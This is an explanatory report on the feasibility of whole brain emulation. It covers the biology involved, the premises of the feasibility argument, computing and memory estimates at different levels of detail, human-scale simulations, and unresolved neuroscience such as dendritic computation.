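# Is brain emulation feasible when the brain is not fully understood, and does the rest of the body matter?

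## What is a brain emulation, and what would make one feasible?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal processes of a brain at a chosen level of detail, and through them the brain's behaviour. An emulation of a complete human brain is usually called a whole brain emulation, or more loosely an upload. Nobody has built one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic plan, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The study grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later authors use much of its vocabulary.

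There are two reasons to doubt the plan. Neuroscientists do not fully understand the brain, so a model may leave out something important that nobody has noticed. Nerves, hormones and immune signals also connect a living brain to the body, and some of these connections may still be undiscovered.

### The biology that an emulation has to capture

The human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many other cells. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) takes the neuron figure from a 2009 cell count, with an uncertainty of about 8 billion either way. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The axon's branches end at synapses, junctions where a thin gap separates one cell from the next.

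Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. If that voltage reaches a threshold, proteins called ion channels open, ions rush in, and the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. At the axon's end, the spike lets calcium into the cell. The calcium can trigger the release of neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. This opens ion channels that push the next neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold.

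Modellers often represent this last step with one number, the synaptic weight or strength, which sets how much a spike through the synapse affects the receiving cell. This number changes with the past activity of both cells, among other things, and neuroscientists call such changes synaptic plasticity. Neurons also alter their own responsiveness, and synapses grow and die. A model with fixed weights could therefore not learn as a brain does. Counts of human synapses are much rougher than counts of neurons. The estimates that Carlsmith collects mostly range from 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) to 10¹⁵, and any calculation that starts from the number of synapses has the same tenfold uncertainty.

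Textbook accounts of how the brain processes information focus on spikes and synapses, but other mechanisms are involved too. Neurons release neuromodulators, chemicals that often act slowly and spread widely, changing how whole groups of neurons respond. Glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells, were long seen as support cells, but they may also take part in processing. Some neurons exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions. Carlsmith adds several more mechanisms and warns that the list is incomplete.

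A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, but it would leave out a good deal. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe the state of that network in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation, which are chemical tags that alter what proteins do. The main dispute is over how much of this a model needs.

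### Emulation against simulation

In this report, "simulation" and "emulation" have different meanings, although they are interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them, while an emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the person's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same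 pages.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x*, receive inputs *I* and produce outputs *O*, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule *f* takes the system from one moment to the next, and *g* turns its state into behaviour. A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model is not an emulation, because its *F* has nothing to do with the author's neurons.

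This definition is too demanding if taken strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. At any given moment, an emulation of a person would then have to make a choice that the person might have made, but not necessarily the same one.

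Anyone emulating a brain has to choose a level of detail, just as a program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but ignores the physics of its circuits. A point neuron is a model cell with no spatial structure that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage, so it can represent what happens along a dendrite. Finer models represent chemical concentrations or, at the extreme, single molecules.

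How good must a model be to count at all? On the website of the 2025 report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, define a "minimal brain emulation" by five requirements:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains its wiring;
- it represents a diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons;
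- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

Even "whole brain" has no settled meaning. The threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website, but 90% of the neurons in the report's full text.

These criteria are for classifying a model, not for measuring how faithful it is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which can be measured only by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain. The criteria exclude some impressive work, such as a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It ran 86 billion model neurons on a supercomputer, which matches the scale of a human brain, but it is not a minimal emulation. Its wiring was partly guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a cell, and its neurons averaged 600 synapses each, where a real brain has five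 to ten times as many.

The list of five also omits neuromodulators, plasticity and the body. Schons, who led the project, uses a much stricter working definition in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, where a "biologically faithful" emulation requires compartment models, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators with feedback, and a virtual body. The two definitions differ roughly on the points that the two doubts raise, and a claim that emulation is near or far means little unless it is clear which definition is meant.

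### What the model is supposed to achieve

A project could aim at a generic human brain, at a particular person's brain, or only at doing what brains can do.

Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can learn, but it need not have anyone's memories. An "individual" emulation must resemble one particular brain more than any other and retain most of that brain's memories and skills. It needs a more complete scan, because averages over many people might fill gaps in a generic brain but would not contain one person's memories. Participants at the 2007 workshop disagreed about how much detail is needed to capture individuality. Some thought that spiking neurons with changeable synapses might be enough, while others thought that an emulation would need the currents and ion channels inside each cell.

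A related goal is a "digital twin", a model of a specific person's brain that updates as new measurements arrive. In the University of Warwick's article *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Ruohan Zhang, lead author of the 2026 review it covers, argues that a twin shifts the question from how many cells a computer can simulate to how much of one living brain anyone can observe.

Task performance is a different goal. Carlsmith defines it as having the right relationship between inputs and outputs, regardless of the internal process. An example is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. He measures the computing power this would take in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a basic arithmetic step such as addition or multiplication. The measure applies even if the brain does nothing resembling these steps.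 It is incomplete because a computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough.

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge. If the old bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, though a cleverer design might use fewer. Similarly, we can learn from the brain that some amount of computing is enough for a task, but not that the task requires that much. His estimates concern matching the brain's performance on tasks, which is a looser target than emulation. If someone built a machine that matched people at every task, it would not follow that anyone could emulate a brain.

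Whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is a further question. Sandberg and Bostrom list both as possible criteria of success but set them aside, as do most others who argue about feasibility.

### What "feasible" can mean

The weakest claim is that an emulation is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in physics or mathematics rules it out. The usual support is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can compute any function that a physical system computes. If brain activity is such a function, a computer can in principle compute it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this does not make the computation practical. They think that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly succeed even if quantum effects mattered to the mind, but they warn that computing at that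 level may be fundamentally infeasible.

A stronger claim is that people could build an emulation with foreseeable resources, meaning instruments, computers and budgets that could realistically be developed from present ones. Present resources are not enough, since mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond technical and economic reach, according to the University of Warwick. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance*, a short summary of the 2025 project, estimates that an effort on the human brain would cost more than $10 billion and compares it to the Human Genome Project and CERN. It also identifies a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

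In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human emulation "likely a few decades away", and emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish within three to eight years. Schons also expects a human emulation within the next few decades. These opinions are hardly independent, because the institute's article is about the report that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote that report, works at the institute. People who choose to work on a problem may also be more hopeful about it than their colleagues.

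A sceptic who expects no emulation this century and an enthusiast who insists that physics permits one may not disagree about anything.

### The case for feasibility, premise by premise

The argument that a human brain emulation is feasible needs five things to be true.

1. **Computability.** A computer can calculate the brain's relevant processes, or whatever it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
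2. **Scale separation.** Above some level of detail, a model can summarise finer processes without changing what the brain does.
3. **Measurement.** Scientists can obtain the facts that a model needs at that level, including how the parts respond and change.
4. **Hardware.** A computer that people could actually build can run the model.
5. **The body.** Whatever the brain needs from the rest of the body, the modellers can supply or replace.

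Most of these correspond to assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom state openly. Their study covers measurement mainly through engineering requirements for scanning and the assumption that scientists can understand the model's smallest parts well enough to simulate them.

Full understanding of the brain is deliberately left off the list. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs the former. Suppose that rhythmic activity across many neurons helps to bind the parts of a concept together. A model with the right neurons and connections would produce the rhythm even if its builders didn't know what it was for. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". But Sandberg and Bostrom concede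 in the 2008 study that builders need some understanding of function to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the emulation works.

The case for feasibility depends more on scale separation than on any other premise. Scale separation means that processes on very different scales of size, time or energy in a complex system are uncoupled, so one can predict the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's examples is a laser, whose light can be described accurately with a few large-scale quantities, without following each atom. In a computer, logical operations are similarly insulated from the details of electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so predicting them requires simulating the small scales too.

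A brain emulation might only need to model detail down to the scale of synapses, if a simple rule for signals and strengths can replace the underlying chemistry. It might instead need to go lower and model concentrations of molecules, though not the individual molecules. There is some reason for caution, because very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable scale exists. Experiments will have to determine whether one does.

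Unknown complexity would first challenge scale separation, the assumption that an emulation can leave out detail below a certain scale. If current models omit a process inside neurons or glia that matters, an emulation needs finer detail than the modellers thought, and therefore more measurements and more computation. The 2008 study roughly estimates that the computing power required rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for single molecules. The brain would still be computable unless the unknown process is not. Emulation could therefore be possible in principle but beyond any machine or microscope that people could build.

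The doubt about the body concerns the fifth premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom call brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and only some parts of the body. The mild form of the doubt is that the model needs embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body and environment, so that it can sense and move. The stronger form is that hormones, immune signals and the nerves of the gut and heart are part of the process that produces thought and behaviour, so a brain model without them would use the wrong rule for how its state changes from one moment to the next. If those bodily processes had to be modelled in fine detail, emulation would also require more measurement and more powerful hardware.

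An undiscovered bodily system would raise both doubts at once, because modellers cannot deliberately supply a signal they do not know about. Its importance would also depend on the goal of the emulation. Carlsmith, who is interested in task performance, counts only the brain's contribution to tasks that also rely on the body. Someone who wants to emulate a particular person has to ask how much of that person's behaviour depends on signals from outside the skull.

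## How much computing power would an emulation need at each level of detail?

The computing power an emulation needs depends on which of the brain's processes the model includes. Published estimates span 28 powers of ten, mostly because of disagreement about the level of detail, but partly because of rough guesses and a few arithmetic errors. Carlsmith's best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks.

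### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from the abstract modules of classical AI down to quantum interactions. Each level adds finer detail to the one above it. They gave full estimates for eight of the levels, all for a human brain running in real time.

| Level of detail | What the model adds | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
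| Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes, the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ions and ion channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
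| Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Each processing figure is the product of three numbers: the things the model tracks, the operations needed to update each one, and the updates per second. For neuron populations, Sandberg and Bostrom count 10¹³ connections between groups and allow one operation per connection, 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second.

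The spiking network has 10¹⁵ synapses, each updated a thousand times per second at ten operations per update, which comes to 10¹⁹ operations per second. As Carlsmith noticed, this is ten times the 10¹⁸ that Sandberg and Bostrom give in the table.

The electrophysiology figure of 10²² operations per second is uncertain by a similar amount. It comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by a thousand operations and 10,000 updates per second. But Sandberg and Bostrom give the requirement for each compartment as a thousand operations per *millisecond*, which taken literally makes the total 10²¹. Multiplying the 10²² figure by the ten state variables in each compartment, as they do at finer levels, would make it 10²³.

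From the metabolome downwards, the model has 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks more in each one at each level: first a hundred small molecules, then a thousand proteins and other substances, then ten states for each protein. The jump at the bottom of the table, from the distribution of complexes to single molecules, comes mainly from shorter time steps. The number of things to track grows by a factor of 10⁴, but the number of updates grows by 10⁹, because molecules move so fast that the model has to advance in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

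Memory is simpler to estimate because it only requires counting the parts and assigning bytes to each. A synapse in the spiking network needs eight bytes, four to record which cells it connects and four for its current state. Moving from spiking neurons to electrophysiology increases memory by only a quarter, but processing by a factor of 10,000.

Sandberg and Bostrom call the underlying counts "quite debatable", and other estimates differ widely from theirs. Carlsmith collects several from researchers who simulate brains. In 2012 Henry Markram, who is known for very detailed simulations of brain tissue, put a detailed human model at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times less than Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiology figure. In 2018 he estimated about 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular simulation in real time, more than ten trillion times less than their 2008 figure for single molecules. Estimates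 for what is nominally the same level of detail can therefore differ by many powers of ten, because people count different things or choose different time steps.

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues quote the 2008 range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which covers every row of the table except single molecules. There is a practical case for leaving out that level. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and at best a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

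The 2025 report also quotes a range for storage, from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but the upper figure seems to be a mistake. It comes from an appendix to the 2008 study, which describes a model with 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron, and fourteen one-byte values per compartment. Those inputs give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, so using the larger figure would overestimate the memory for a compartment model by a factor of a hundred billion.

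In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s in the table. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need to include protein complexes. Carlsmith warns that the participants were probably far from a random sample of neuroscientists. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute centres its estimates on detailed electrophysiology, but it relies on opinion from the same workshop, so it is not independent evidence.

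### Two reference models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues did not try to settle which level is necessary. They worked out the cost of two specific models instead.

In the simpler one, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a point neuron whose voltage builds up as input arrives, leaks away between inputs, and resets after a spike. Each incoming spike causes a synaptic current that rises and falls in a fixed shape.

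In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments, and each compartment runs the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the flow of sodium and potassium through a membrane. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the processing in dendrites. The synapses have short-term plasticity. Each spike uses up some of a synapse's resources, which then recover, so the effect of a spike depends on how recently others arrived.

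The neurons themselves take fairly little computing power to simulate. A leaky integrate-and-fire unit needs between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs from a few hundred operations per millisecond to well over a thousand. With five compartments per neuron, at a thousand operations per millisecond each, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is far below the 10²² in the 2008 table, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron about 10,000 compartments.

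Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither model is an upper bound on the computing power needed. Both leave out neuromodulators, glia and the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation of either kind could not form new memories. A detailed model might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the computing power needed rises in proportion. With five hundred compartments per neuron, the neurons alone would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

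The estimates also cover only the computing power needed to run a model. The builders first have to fit its parameters to experimental data, which can mean running it many times and adjusting it after each run. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure for fitting, because the computation required depends so much on the model, the data and the method. If a model's parameters can't be measured directly, fitting it could easily take more computation than running it afterward.

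### Updating everything, or only what changes

Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so they usually account for most of the computation. How much computation they need depends on how the program handles time.

A time-stepped program updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. It then uses a single calculation to find how far the synapse's state has decayed since the last spike, and adds the effect of the new one.

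Take 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the estimates for a human brain, and allow two operations per update. A time-stepped program makes 10,000 updates a second, so it needs

10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 2 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

For the event-driven program, the number of updates depends on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, relying mostly on calculations of how much energy spikes cost the brain. The requirement falls to

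10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The result is the same in principle but takes only between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much arithmetic. If neurons average ten spikes a second, which some experts consider possible, it still takes only a thousandth as much.

Switching to event-driven updates saves computation only on the parts of a model that change when spikes arrive. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously, so a program generally has to update it at every time step, and the five-compartment model would still need 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for its neurons. With the less demanding synapses of the example above, the switch would therefore cut the total by only about a factor of six. With 10¹⁵ synapses and ten operations per update, the synapses would need 10²⁰ FLOP/s in a time-stepped program, and the switch would cut the total more than two-hundredfold. Zanichelli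 and colleagues find a reduction of several orders of magnitude even for their complex model, which is possible only if synapses account for nearly all of its computation in a time-stepped program. Gap junctions and drifting chemicals also have effects between spikes, so a model that included them would benefit less.

Event-driven programs also have to keep track of every event, which can cancel out much of the computation they save when many neurons fire at once in a densely connected network. Zanichelli and colleagues found that most simulation programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips now standard in AI, still lack event-driven operations.

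Some engineers have built the principle into chips. Such "neuromorphic" hardware places memory next to many small processors that respond to spikes. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, with room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take nearly 800 at the low estimate of 10¹⁴ and nearly 8,000 at the high one, because Hala Point has room for only about a hundred synapses per neuron.

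### Memory and the links between chips

A simulated synapse takes up memory even when it is silent. At 4 bytes per state variable, 10¹⁴ synapses with one variable each need 400 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ need 4,000. Short-term plasticity requires perhaps three variables per synapse, which raises the total to between 1,200 and 12,000 terabytes. The program must also store which neuron each synapse connects to. A 32-bit number can label only about 4.3 billion neurons, too few for a human brain, so a full address takes 37 bits unless the programmers compress it. The neurons themselves need much less memory. With five compartments per neuron and four variables per compartment, they take about 7 terabytes for the whole brain.

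Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran an early simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of the simulated synapses, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a harder problem than memory. They thought large computers would soon hold a whole brain's connections in working memory, but that running the model in real time would take longer. Since then, processing has improved much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, in 2004 with El Capitan, an American one, in 2024. Processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity 540-fold. The speed at which chips can fetch data has also lagged behind processing, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Every two years, peak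 arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the rate of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate of sending data between chips 1.4-fold.

In the worked example, memory bandwidth limits the emulation far more than arithmetic does. xAI's Colossus cluster, as first built in 2024, had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s at low precision. The time-stepped synapses need 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 2% of that. But the program must also read every synapse's state 10,000 times a second, which at 4 bytes per synapse comes to 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory, so the cluster can read about 3.35 × 10¹⁷, a twelfth of what the program needs. Writing the new values back doubles the memory traffic. The emulation would run at least 12 to 24 times slower than a real brain, with almost all of the arithmetic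 units idle.

AI neural networks largely avoid this problem because a program can fetch a weight once and use it on many inputs at the same time. A brain model processes only one brain's activity, so it does just one or two calculations with each number it fetches.

An event-driven program reads far less data, which eases this constraint, but it needs the same amount of storage. In the simpler 2025 model, it would use fewer than ten FLOP/s per byte stored, while El Capitan provides more than 300. The builders would have to buy the machine for its memory and leave most of its processing power unused.

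The remaining problem is communication between chips, since no single chip can hold a human brain model. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) describes connectivity as a central difficulty that estimates often overlook, and puts the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, and each delivery carries a 37-bit address between chips, the traffic is about 4 million gigabits per second and the equipment costs about $40 million. A large project could afford that, and a good program would reduce the cost by sending each spike to a chip only once and copying it there.

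Communication delay is harder to overcome by adding hardware. In a real-time run, chips must exchange spikes many times a second, and each must wait for any spikes that could affect its next step. Adding chips increases total processing power, but also the number of places each message may have to go. An analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, found that memory bandwidth and the delay between chips were the key limits for every type of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to models with many compartments. The problem was worst when there were many neurons and each received many inputs.

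### Simulations at human scale

At least two teams have run models with roughly as many neurons as a human brain or a large part of one. Both models used point neurons and ran much slower than real time.

Hiroshi Yamaura and colleagues used the K computer, a now-retired Japanese supercomputer, to simulate a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The cerebellum is a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds, or almost ten minutes. The team tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its activity resembled recordings from animals. The simulation was further from a whole brain than its neuron count suggests. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, but most of them are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses, and simulating synapses takes most of the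 computing power.

In the larger run, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, with about 6 million neurons on each. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how active it was. It had about 5 × 10¹³ synapses, half the low estimate for a human brain and a twentieth of the high one. Its output closely matched the blood-flow signals that MRI records in a resting brain, but the team had also used such signals to tune the model, so the match partly reflects that tuning. These signals also average over huge numbers of neurons, and many different networks could produce the same average.

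The wiring in such a model is largely invented, but a wrong connection takes as much memory and arithmetic as a right one. The Fudan run is therefore good evidence that existing computers can store a network of point neurons approaching human scale and transmit its spikes at about a hundredth of natural speed. It is not evidence that the network works as a brain does, and running it on a faster computer would not change that.

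Even the hardware result may not carry over exactly to a real connectome. Traffic between chips depends on which neurons connect to which. If real long-range connections are harder to group onto the same chips than invented ones, an accurate model would run more slowly. The computation an event-driven program needs also depends on how often neurons fire, and a network with the wrong wiring may fire too much or too little.

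### How far present machines reach

El Capitan comes close to meeting the requirements of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network. It performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which exceeds the speed in their table but is only about a sixth of the corrected 10¹⁹. It has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, roughly two-thirds of the 8,000 they call for. The first version of Colossus, at 80 gigabytes per chip, had the full 8,000 terabytes and ten times the corrected speed. This comparison slightly favors Colossus, because its peak speed is for 16-bit numbers and El Capitan's speed is for more precise 64-bit ones. AI clusters have also grown since then, so these figures understate what exists now.

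Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar result from their own two models. By their estimates, modern GPUs could emulate a roundworm or a fruit fly, a mouse would need a fairly small cluster, and a human brain would need one comparable to Colossus. They add that these figures are theoretical, and that real programs rarely come near a machine's peak speed. Simulating a body and a virtual environment would add little, less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates.

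Emulating electrophysiology at the 2008 level of detail is still beyond current computers. It needs 10²² FLOP/s, a hundred times the peak speed of the first Colossus and nearly 6,000 times the speed of El Capitan. It also needs 10,000 terabytes of memory, which is only slightly more than Colossus had. Moving the data would be an even bigger problem than processing it, because reading all of that memory 10,000 times a second would take about 300 times Colossus's memory bandwidth.

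Sandberg and Bostrom expected this level by 2033 on their optimistic forecast and 2068 on their cautious one, both nominally for a $1 million computer. But the optimistic dates extrapolate from the speed of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which cost about $100 million. They make more sense as forecasts for the world's fastest machine at any price. Even then, progress has been slower than forecast. The same trend gives more than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 2024, but El Capitan reached less than a fifth of that, when a leading supercomputer typically cost about $600 million. AI clusters are above the trend line if their lower-precision calculations count, and that precision may be good enough for signals as noisy as the brain's.

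In a study that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to limit conventional supercomputers to a maximum speed somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. If he was right, emulating detailed electrophysiology would require more efficient programs or a new kind of hardware, and emulating the brain in finer detail certainly would.

An emulation can run slower than real time. At a hundredth of natural speed, it needs a hundredth of the processing and bandwidth, so a large AI cluster might almost be able to run one at the electrophysiology level. One day of the emulated person's life would then take more than three months, which might be acceptable for an experiment but would rule out a conversation or a body in the physical world. Running slowly does not reduce the memory needed. A model at the metabolome level needs a million terabytes at any speed, about 185 times as much as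 El Capitan has.

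## What is not yet known about the brain, and what would each unknown add to the cost?

Neuroscientists' knowledge of a brain can be incomplete in three ways. They may know that a mechanism exists but not know its values, such as the strength of a particular synapse. They may know about a mechanism but not whether it matters much to behaviour. Or there may be a mechanism they have not discovered.

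Unmeasured values, like invented wiring, barely change the computing power needed to run a model, but they add work in measuring the brain and fitting the model to data. Some values may not need to be precise. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which sets the rhythm of muscle movements. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, and very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced much the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, and most models can't reproduce those changes, so values that work in one mode may fail in another.

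If a model has to include an extra mechanism, the added computation depends on how many units there are, how often the program updates each one, and how many operations an update takes. The brain's non-neuronal cells, mostly glia, are an easy example. There are about 85 billion of them. If each needs an update 10 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update, they add

85 billion × 10 × 1,000 = 8.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

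or about 10¹⁵. That would double Carlsmith's best guess for matching the brain's task performance. It would add only 0.2% to the 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that a model with five detailed compartments per neuron already needs. The number of operations per update is a guess in nearly every calculation of this sort, so the results are good to within a factor of ten at best.

### Dendrites and ion channels

A point neuron just adds up its inputs, but a real dendrite has ion channels that can produce local spikes. It also has NMDA receptors, which open fully only if a neurotransmitter has bound to them and the membrane voltage is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the simulated neurons of *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, NMDA receptors boosted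 pairs of closely timed inputs enough to trigger a spike. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, certain calcium channels let a dendrite compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both, which no unit that simply sums its inputs and applies a threshold can do.

Some evidence suggests that these dendritic effects matter to behaviour. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron whose dendrites and cell body seem to carry out multiplication and logarithms. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Carlsmith still considers the importance of dendrites unclear, because many of the other results come from tissue in a dish and some appear only with special patterns of input.

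The main evidence that emulation would take a very large amount of computation is a 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into an existing compartment model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of excitatory cell in the cortex. They trained a deep neural network to predict the model's voltage and spikes from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond. By Carlsmith's account of the 2020 preprint, they needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and predicted spikes very accurately. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

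The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. It uses each of them about once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, so a single neuron needs

9.2 million × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

For 86 billion neurons, the total is nearly 2 × 10²¹. Carlsmith puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

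This total is probably too high. Most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which are very different from large pyramidal cells. The cortex has only about 10 to 20 billion neurons, so the figure for the cortex alone would be 2 to 4 × 10²⁰. The network was also larger than necessary, since four layers performed nearly as well as seven.

A better-designed network makes a much bigger difference. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) models the same simulated cell with a network that keeps a running summary of past inputs in a set of slowly fading memory units. The earlier network had no such memory, so it had to reprocess a long stretch of past input at every step. The new model predicted spikes just as accurately with about 53,000 parameters, and a version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only about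 8,000. If the smaller version also uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it would reduce the computation needed for 86 billion neurons to roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The size of the 2021 network therefore reflects the kind of network more than the complexity of the neuron. The neuron is still not simple, because the new model needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and simplifying how it combined inputs made it less accurate.

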